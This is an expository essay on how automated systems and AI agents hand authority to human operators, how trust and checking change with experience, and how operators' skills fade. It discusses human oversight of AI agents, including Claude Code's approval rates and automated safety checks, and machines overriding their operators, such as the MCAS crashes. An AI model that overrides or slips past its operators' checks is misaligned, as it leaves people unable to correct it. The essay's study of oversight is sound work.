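Software engineers often build self-adjusting machines around a loop called MAPE-K, in which the machine monitors, analyses, plans and executes, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The loop was designed for machines that run without people. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds a human partner to every step, with examples from a system of rescue drones.

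The machine starts by collecting data about the task, itself and the person. Data about the task include events such as a new victim or a lost signal. Data about the machine include its confidence in its own output. Data about the person include workload and response times, which the machine can pick up from on-screen inputs, radio controllers, eye trackers or brain interfaces. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload. All of these signals are indirect. A slow response may come from an overloaded operator or one who is thinking carefully, and a detector that mistakes a child for a radiator may report high confidence.

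The machine then checks whether the data meet a condition for switching. The National Academies list several triggers: a set period of time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, a physiological measure, and a prediction from a model of the person. In the framework of Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the machine requests support when confidence is low. It can also change the type and frequency of its alerts when the person starts to respond more slowly.

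Triggers for passing authority can conflict. When the search robot finds two injured people at once, the operator's workload jumps, which is a reason to give work to the machine, but choosing whom to reach first is also a moral decision, which favors giving it to the operator. A single setting for more or less autonomy cannot satisfy both. The robot could instead take over the steering and the camera, freeing the operator to decide whom to reach first.

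Next, the machine announces the switch. The operator needs to know which task is being transferred, when and why, and needs a way to confirm taking it over. Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn that a static picture of the machine's state becomes outdated within seconds, so the display has to keep updating while the operator reads it. Otherwise the operator may take over a robot that is no longer where the display shows it.

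The loop can also make authority switch back and forth. Suppose the robot hands over the steering whenever the operator's workload is low and takes it back whenever it is high. Steering raises the workload, so the robot soon takes over again. The workload then drops, and the robot hands the steering back. Thermostats avoid this problem by using two thresholds, such as turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A robot could use a gap between two workload limits, or wait a minimum time before switching again. Both methods can delay urgent switches, so the robot needs a way to bypass them in emergencies. In 2022 the National Academies still listed workload spikes and untimely interruptions among the problems that needed research.

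### Who may change authority

An operator can formally have final authority and still have little influence over whether they or the machine decides. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of ten levels of automation. At level five, the machine acts if the human approves. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level seven, it acts and then informs the human.

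At level five, the machine does not act if a distracted operator fails to respond, whereas at level six it goes ahead. If the veto window is shorter than the time the operator needs to understand the proposal, level six is effectively the same as level seven. Gao and colleagues argue that humans should keep the final authority over critical decisions however capable the machine is. A veto that nobody has time to use would meet that requirement only formally.

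The most serious failures occur when a machine can keep taking authority back. On Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, an automatic system called MCAS wrongly registered that the nose was too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots struggled to bring it up. Both aircraft crashed. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a tug-of-war between competing plans that the system was not designed to detect or resolve.

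Letting a machine take authority without asking is sometimes justified. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into terrain. Asking the pilot for approval in the last moments before impact would be pointless. The National Academies report that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. People can still exercise control beforehand by deciding when the system may intervene and when it must return the aircraft to the pilot.

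Handing authority to a person also needs limits. A machine that can hand over control at any moment can leave its operator responsible for a situation that is already beyond saving, as when an automated car returns control in difficult traffic. The operator should be able to decline, which requires the machine to have a safe fallback. Neither the human nor the machine should be able to make a temporary transfer permanent during the task, because that would change the approved structure.

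### Handover as a time budget

A handover gives a person real control only if they can act before it is too late. Designers can check this by comparing two times:

time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The time available runs from the alert to the first irreversible act. The time needed covers everything until the person's command takes effect, including any radio delay.

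Suppose the search robot is about to push open a blocked door. It detects a warm shape behind the door and alerts the operator 8 seconds before it starts to push. If the shape is a person, the push could bring rubble down on them. The operator is talking to a rescuer when the alert sounds.

| Step | Time needed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and turn to the screen | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
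| Understand what is behind the door and what might fall | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Decide whether to stop the robot | 4 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Send the command and have it take effect | 2 seconds | 18 seconds |

After 8 seconds the operator is still working out what the picture shows. The handover is 10 seconds too short, so the operator has only nominal control over the push, even though the stop button works and the rules require a human to decide.

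A **safe waiting state** removes the deadline. The robot stops in front of the door and waits for an answer. The operator can take as long as waiting remains safe, which may be several minutes in a stable building and much less in a burning one. Waiting also harms the person behind the door if they are bleeding, and if the radio link fails, the answer may never come.

An **earlier alert** has to come at least 10 seconds sooner. If the robot moves at half a metre per second, it must raise the alarm 9 metres before the door instead of 4. It may not be able to detect the warm shape from there, so the alert would involve more guesswork and the operator would get more false alarms.

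A **rule set beforehand** could forbid the robot from pushing any door with a warm shape behind it. The robot can apply this rule within the 8 seconds, even without a radio link. But the rule depends on the heat sensor, so it doesn't cover a person hidden from the sensor by rubble.

These repairs work best together. The rule makes the robot stop, the waiting state gives the operator time, and the earlier alert shortens the wait. Designers can also reduce the time the operator needs, for example by showing a picture with a yes-or-no question instead of a paragraph of text. They should plan for slow responses as well as typical ones, because if 18 seconds is the average, many handovers will take longer.

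This problem is harder for cars because stopping in a fast lane would create a new danger. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 220 metres in 8 seconds and 500 metres in 18. To give a driver 18 seconds, the car must either detect a hazard half a kilometre ahead or be able to reach a safe place by itself.

Research on automation suggests that drivers will need a generous time budget for taking over. The National Academies describe an "automation conundrum": the more reliable and extensive the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and be able to take over. They also describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when it works but can worsen them when it fails. These findings come from various simulated tasks, so they don't establish how many seconds a driver needs. But they suggest that testing an alert driver who expects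 the handover will underestimate the time needed, even before drivers become less attentive over weeks of use.

Intermediate levels of automation help people stay aware of the situation, but generally not enough to solve the problem. A clearer display helps only once the person looks at it. The committee therefore called for ways to draw attention to unusual events and to rebuild a person's understanding quickly.

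### Dividing patients under time pressure

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested how different divisions of authority feel to the people involved. Seven health professionals in the Netherlands sorted simulated patients during a pandemic. In each round they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home, and there were not enough beds. Patients got worse while they waited for a decision.

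The professionals first worked alone and then with a software agent in three arrangements:

- The agent gave advice, and the professional made every decision.
- The agent divided the patients between itself and the professional, who could change the division.
- The agent made every decision, following values that the professional had stated in advance, and the professional could only watch.

When the agent only gave advice, the professionals made every decision and felt in control and responsible. Five of the seven ranked this arrangement first. Yet many changed their decision when the agent disagreed with them, because they thought its advice reflected what doctors generally do. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from the choices of ten people without medical expertise, so the professionals felt in control while misunderstanding the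 system that was influencing them.

When the agent divided the patients, five professionals found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients too, since the agent could fill the last intensive-care bed while they were still considering their own patient. The other two relied on the agent and had more time for their own patients. All of them valued the option to change the division. But two said that reading the explanations took too long, and they left patients with the agent without checking. Van der Waa and colleagues had foreseen that if reviewing the division takes longer than the time available, people may feel in control because they can change it, even though they lack the time to do so well.

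The third arrangement is the most informative about rules set beforehand. Each patient got a score of 1, 2 or 3 for mild, average or severe symptoms. The professional's answers to four questions, about age, profession, gender and family, could each add or subtract 0.25. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward. A severely ill patient with three features that counted against them would score 2.25 and go to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms and two features in their favour would score 2.5 and qualify for intensive care. The answers could decide who got a bed, but none of the professionals felt that giving them was a form of control, and they felt little responsibility for what the agent did.

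Seven people are too few for firm comparisons, and everyone went through the arrangements in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order of the three arrangements. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Only 54% did overall, partly because the shortage of beds made full compliance impossible. Compliance was highest when human and agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent only advised. An agent working alone did not do significantly better than a person working alone.

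Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, so one could not have told from them which team was following the guidelines best. Some participants also did what the agent could not, sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse off who might arrive later. This broke the guideline for one patient but helped the participants follow the guidelines better for the group as a whole.

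The values that participants stated in advance did not predict their decisions, even when they worked without an agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was unsuitable, and abstract questions may not reveal what people care about in a real case. Either way, a rule set beforehand can solve the time problem and still lead to the wrong decision, because people may not know in advance what they would want.

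### Taking decisions back from a firefighting robot

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested their mixed-initiative design with 72 participants. Each participant supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, as they searched a burning office building for victims. The robots predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. They made the decisions that scored below a threshold themselves and passed the rest to the participant, who could always change the allocation.

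The predictions came from a survey in which 54 people had rated firefighting situations. For the decision to send firefighters in to rescue a victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety limit, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Each is 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

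The survey suggested that people become uncomfortable with a robot making a decision when the decision's sensitivity reaches about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues set one robot's threshold at 3.5 and the other's at 5.0. The cautious robot would therefore pass the decision in the example to the human, and the more autonomous one would keep it. In the experiment, the cautious robot passed on 71% of its decisions and the other passed on 19%.

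53% of participants noticed the difference. Of those, 58% preferred the cautious robot and 29% the more autonomous one. Participants were supposed to take back decisions that the autonomous robot kept despite a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, but on average they did so in only 27% of cases. A designer could therefore shift most of the decisions from human to machine by changing one number in the software, without changing users' right to take back any decision, and about half the users would not notice.

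The decisions left with the robot may not all have been failures of control. The 4.2 threshold reflects the average comfort of survey respondents, so an individual participant could reasonably have been happy to let the robot decide. In interviews, participants mostly said they had not intervened because they trusted the robot and found it competent. In the earlier study by Verhagen and colleagues, all five experts in a focus group agreed that the reason for a missed intervention matters. Misses caused by overload pointed to a lack of meaningful control. Misses by operators who could not have known that a decision was sensitive raised the question of whether the designer should be responsible instead.

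Participants took back more decisions from the robot when it described the possible consequences of each option than when it showed which factors had produced its score or gave no additional information. With the autonomous robot, this effect grew as decisions became more sensitive. But consequence explanations did not significantly raise the overall measure of meaningful control, which combined five scores by taking the lowest.

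Handing over more decisions also has a drawback. Experienced control, which covered things like time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weakest score in 26% of cases with the cautious robot and 12% with the autonomous one. The cautious robot still came out slightly ahead overall, at 51% against 47%. Most participants were young and highly educated, and they played a two-dimensional game in which no one could die. Real firefighters might intervene more often because they recognise the danger, or less often because they have more to do.

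### When both act, or neither does

A handover can also fail because the partners disagree about who has authority. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA, a hazard analysis method, to cover such cases. STPA treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. Giving a command can be unsafe, and so can failing to give it, giving it too early or too late, or keeping it up for too long or too short a time.

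With two controllers, the analysis has to cover combinations. If a human and a machine can each give two commands, there are four commands that may or may not occur, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A third controller raises the number to 64. Analysts must also consider the order in which commands start and end. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to automate part of this work. Whether a combination is dangerous depends on the context, as these examples for the search robot show:

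| Combination | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Both steer | The operator turns left to avoid a hole, the obstacle avoidance turns right, and the robot drives straight ahead |
| Neither steers | The operator thinks the robot has resumed its search, while it waits for a command under a burning ceiling |
| The operator stops before the robot starts | The robot is halfway up the stairs |
| The robot starts before the operator stops | A delayed command from the operator cancels the robot's own correction |
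| The operator approves a route too late | Part of the floor on that route has collapsed |

In most of these cases, each partner may be acting sensibly on the information it has, so testing the robot and training the operator separately would not reveal the problem. The crashes involving MCAS belong in the first row. The triage agent caused a milder conflict, over a shared resource, when it filled the last bed while a professional was still deciding.

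Approval can also come too late because the software updates its plan too often. In an example that Kopeikin and colleagues take from earlier work, software proposes plans for a fleet of drones and an operator approves them. If each update forces the operator to start reviewing again, the operator may never finish, or may approve a plan that no longer serves the mission. More frequent updates would make the software look more responsive in a test without a human, but with an operator they use up the time available for review.

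The method identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it will. When Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, the systems not yet in service had more complex forms of collaboration than those already flying, though the sample was not representative. Experience with current systems may therefore be a poor guide to the next ones.

Pilots hand over control in a spoken exchange to avoid confusion over who is flying. One offers control, the other accepts it, and the first confirms. A robot could similarly keep steering until the operator confirms having taken over, and stop somewhere safe if no confirmation comes. Each approval could also apply to one version of a plan and expire when the plan changes. The operator would then have to approve the new version, so the software should hold back minor changes until the operator has finished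 reading the plan.

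## How trust and checking change with experience

Designers who set a time budget for a handover have to assume how closely the operator is watching, which changes with practice. After a few hundred rooms, the search operator may only glance at the robot's "no victim" reports and open only the pictures from smoky rooms. Their reliance has grown, meaning they more often act on the robot's output, or let the robot act, without checking. This is a problem only if their trust is no longer calibrated, that is, if it no longer matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand.

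### A model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Each success by the robot adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Expected trust is α as a share of the total:

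trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose that a success is worth 2 to the search operator and a failure is worth 10.

| Event | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 25 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 25 more successes | 75 | 15 | 0.83 |

The operator needs 25 successes to recover from one failure. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, a failure weighed more than a success.

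Trust also becomes more stable in this model, because each new event changes it less as α and β grow. If the robot had succeeded 500 times in a row, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.995 to 0.985. That is reasonable if the failure was a fluke, but if the robot has become worse, the operators with the longest experience will be the slowest to notice.

Stable trust is not necessarily calibrated. For a robot that succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches

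r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where s is the weight of a success and f the weight of a failure. With weights of 2 and 10, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.64. Trust would settle at 0.90 only if successes and failures weighed the same.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' pictures. The participants could see only one of the two tasks at a time, so they had to decide how far to rely on an imperfect threat detector. They reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The model with the largest error was at some disadvantage because it normally also uses data on the person's behaviour, such as interventions. After a training session in which a person reports their trust after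 every task, the new model can estimate trust from the robot's record alone, but further reports make it more accurate. Its error was 0.059 with a report every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

Some participants did not fit the pattern. The trust of the "oscillators" swung widely throughout, and the "disbelievers" hardly trusted the drones, whatever the drones did. A team that sets its checking rules for the average operator will misjudge both groups.

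### What the model leaves out

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant. The model also counts a false alarm and a missed threat as the same kind of failure, although an operator may react to them very differently.

The model assumes that people learn of every outcome immediately, which is a more serious limitation for a search team. An operator who doesn't open the pictures will count a missed victim as an empty room. If half of the failures go unnoticed this way, trust in the robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.79 instead of 0.64. Less checking therefore raises trust, which gives the operator a reason to check even less.

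People can also learn about a machine from each other. *TIP* (2023), a later model for teams of several people and robots, uses ideas from the reputation systems that let online buyers judge a seller they have never dealt with. A new operator may therefore start out trusting a machine because a colleague does, without having the colleague's experience of it.

Trust can also rest on how a partner responds, which a record of successes and failures does not capture. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, call this quality *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Two robots may miss equally many victims, but one of them reports that its heat sensor is blocked and notices when the operator has overlooked an alert. The operator has good reason to trust that robot more. Chiou and Lee propose five criteria for responsivity:

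- the machine has the resources for its task and says so in time when it lacks them;
- it anticipates the person's needs;
- it makes the division of tasks clear;
- it understands the context;
- it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with those of its human partner.

The last criterion could make a machine a better team member but also harder for its operator to control. Chiou and Lee were still turning the criteria into a measure and had not yet tested it with participants, so it is unknown how much responsivity would improve predictions of trust.

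Trust does not fully determine behaviour either. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people may check a chatbot's answers out of routine, however much they trust it, partly because such checks take little effort. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) finds that people keep using conversational AI after errors if they feel it lets them do more. For human control, what people check therefore matters more than how much trust they report.

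### Drivers over four weeks

For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed, following distance and lane position, but the driver must watch the road and hold the wheel. Analysts coded video from highway trips for distracting activities that occupied the eyes and hands, such as eating or handling a phone. The table shows the share of driving time spent on these activities.

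| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the Volvo trial, groups A and B were at first less distracted with the automation than without it, but by the second half they were more distracted with it. Consistent with the early result, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* found a higher workload under partial automation than without it, which may mean that drivers paid more attention to the road.

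Group A also took their hands off the wheel more often over time. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers had both hands off for 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 9.55 times those in the first two weeks and 17.4 times those in manual driving during the same final period. Press coverage can confuse the two comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced the original ten-driver trial in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which now carries a correction that gives "17 times" as the increase since the start. In the later analysis of the same group, that figure is the comparison with manual driving.

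The evidence for the increase comes from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the usable footage with Pilot Assist on totalled one hour for group A and 36 minutes for group B. Group B hardly ever took both hands off the wheel. Group C supplied about 26 hours over the month, far more than the other groups. Its drivers were distracted from the start, and their distraction with Pilot Assist on did not change significantly.

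Unlike the other groups, Group C had to drive a minimum number of highway miles, received training that emphasised the system's benefits, and drove after two software updates that Volvo dealers had installed without being asked. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan says the team could not tell whether the software caused the differences. The trial therefore links Pilot Assist to distraction more consistently than it shows attention declining from week to week. Some drivers may adapt within days, too quickly for a study that compares fortnights to detect.

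### Users of a coding agent

Claude Code is a software agent that writes and runs programs. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, originally set it to ask the user before each action, but users could choose to approve every action automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

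Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something needs correction.

This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Some of the increase may therefore come from experienced users interrupting where they would once have refused. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings steered newcomers towards approving each step. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to supply missing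 technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures do not show how many serious errors users caught or missed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

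Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the testers, who were not working on projects they cared about, might have been more careful with their own files. But step-by-step approval would still be a weak safeguard even if the result were much better, and people evidently form a habit of approving within a single session as well as over months.

### Other studies of repeated use

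Experience does not always increase trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub's Copilot. Trust fell for 16.9% of them after their first use and for 36.6% after extended use. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study with three rounds of questions, participants came to see AI as more reliable overall, but their trust also came to depend more on context. Both results are consistent with people learning what a system can and cannot do.

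*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) studied a month of conversations with an AI about misinformation. Expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The paper describes questioning of the AI as declining, but it rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%, which was still higher than at the start.

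*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI they knew was imperfect. That trust may be sensible if they knew where the AI failed. According to the paper, such studies track whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep the ability to judge without it. Losing that ability is a separate problem from checking less.

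### Complacency or better monitoring?

Researchers use the word *complacency* for a drop in vigilance that the machine's reliability does not justify. But a person who checks less may also have learned where checks are useful. One way to tell the two apart is to ask when a check is worth making:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the probability that the machine has made an error, q is the probability that the check will catch it in time, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of the check. People can learn from experience that p is low in certain situations, which justifies checking less in those situations. A complacent person assumes the same low p in situations where it is higher, or stops thinking about p at all.

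| Evidence | Suggests complacency | Suggests a justified move to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Where checks decline | Everywhere, including unfamiliar and risky cases | Mostly where errors are rare or easy to undo |
| Serious errors | People miss a larger share of them | People catch the same share or more |
| Timing | People step in late, or only after an alarm | People step in while they can still change the outcome |
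| Freed attention | Goes to unrelated activities | Goes to harder cases, plans or results |

The driving trial suggests complacency. Drivers used the freed attention to eat or handle their phones, and at highway speed they had only seconds to notice an error. The trial did not measure whether they would have reacted in time, so it shows that they were less prepared but not how often this would have caused harm.

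For coding agents, the evidence is mixed. Programmers can test the finished work and undo many mistakes, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public programming interface were irreversible. Letting the agent work and then testing the result can therefore be real control. The experiment with dangerous commands even gives people a reason to drop step-by-step approval, because q was so low. But a low q does not reduce the danger. A user who stops approving steps without adding another check saves time but is still exposed to the errors that approval would sometimes have caught.

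Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One would hope for the reverse, with people concentrating on the hardest cases. This is partly because complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. To learn how experience affects checking, researchers would need to measure how many serious errors the same users catch early on and later, for example by planting harmless errors.

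### Attention reminders

The most common remedy in cars is an alert when the driver seems inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system checked whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If not, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

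The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the sounds began, and many had learned how long they could ignore the alerts. They also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving, and the share of time with no hands on the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points.

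Reminders clearly changed behaviour, but they taught drivers to nudge the wheel. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so attention might have declined further without them. Reminders also frustrated drivers. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Lockouts, the most severe measure, fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 involved a single driver.

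A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would measure attention more closely, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Another option is to keep the driver involved in driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers accustomed to shared steering were more willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems switch off when they steer. The study compared drivers of different systems and measured willingness, so it does not establish that shared steering prevents crashes.

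### Displayed uncertainty and forced review

If a machine displays how uncertain it is, people can direct their checks to the doubtful cases. This only works if the machine shows more uncertainty where it is more likely to be wrong. A search robot that confidently mistakes a child for a radiator would direct the operator away from the child. Giving people more information can also make them rely on the machine too much. *Verification Without Distrust* cites one study in which explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations, and another in which fuller explanations of clinical advice led to more trust but also too much reliance. Those studies tested explanations rather than confidence levels, and none of the field studies of drivers and programmers above measured the effect of a confidence display over months.

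The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, an agent that stops when it is unsure. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that it may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. Users might also come to assume that nothing is wrong when it doesn't stop.

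Forced review makes the person approve an action before the machine can go on. The person can still click without judging the action, and the reviews can take a lot of time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to read. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, the testers' average, would spend about 10 hours for each one stopped. At the 5% rate late in a session, it would take about 28 hours.

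Anthropic has therefore made an automated check the default for many users. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, with 110 still getting through. Anthropic also reports that adopters of the check on its business plans completed about 25% more proposed code changes, though teams that adopt a new feature early may differ from the rest. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

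People seem to review more critically when there is more to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of single requests. Many of these rejections probably reflected preferences rather than safety concerns, so 39% is not a rate of caught errors. Even so, the difference is a reason to spend human attention on a few substantial decisions. The search robot's operator could review the search plan and every "no victim" report from a room with smoke or a blocked sensor, and leave ordinary corridors to automatic limits. The team would have to revise what the operator reviews as it learned where the robot fails. It would also have to sample some of the corridors, because an operator who never looks there cannot discover that the robot has started to miss people.

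## How operators gain and lose the skill to step in

An operator who checks the right rooms at the right moment may still step in badly if they are out of practice. Suppose the search robot gets stuck on a broken staircase and the operator has to steer it down by hand. A year ago the operator steered it every day. Since then the robot has nearly always walked on its own, and the operator has taken over only when it was in trouble, which is when steering is hardest.

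### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation in process plants and aircraft cockpits removes the daily practice operators need to be able to take over. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may overshoot too. If the process starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the adjustment. Takeovers also tend to happen in abnormal conditions, which require more skill than usual.

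Operators' knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants then in use depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The better the automation works, the fewer chances people have to practise, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

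Later research on pilots supports the argument that skills fade. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which rarely practised flying skills had declined in automated cockpits, mainly cognitive skills such as navigating and recalling procedures.

### Three kinds of competence

"Skill" can mean several things here, and people gain and lose them in different ways.

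| Competence | For the search operator | What builds it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task unaided | Steering by hand, spotting a person in a raw heat image | Practice with feedback | The machine does the task |
| Judging the machine's work | Seeing that a "no victim" report is wrong | Comparing reports with what was really there | Accepting reports without learning the outcome |
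| Knowing how the machine behaves | Expecting missed victims next to radiators | Working with it in varied conditions | Doing only routine missions, or getting a new version |

After a year, the operator may predict the robot's mistakes better than ever but steer it worse than in the first week. A newly hired firefighter might instead be good at reading heat images but unaware of the robot's blind spots. A single rating of "experience" would not show these differences. Each of the studies below also covers only part of an operator's skill. The colonoscopy studies measure unaided performance, and the study of programmers comes closest to measuring the ability to judge a machine's work.

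### Colonoscopy with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived.

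Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before it was introduced.

The number of examinations also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so there is no way to tell from the data whether it does. The clinics that started with the highest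 rates also had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. But one of them, the number of adenomas per examination, still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall is proportionally as large as the main result, though statistically less certain. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for patients, stayed the same.

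Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. They also point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which would normally raise detection. The later group was also slightly younger, which would lower it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention, for example from watching every frame to exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

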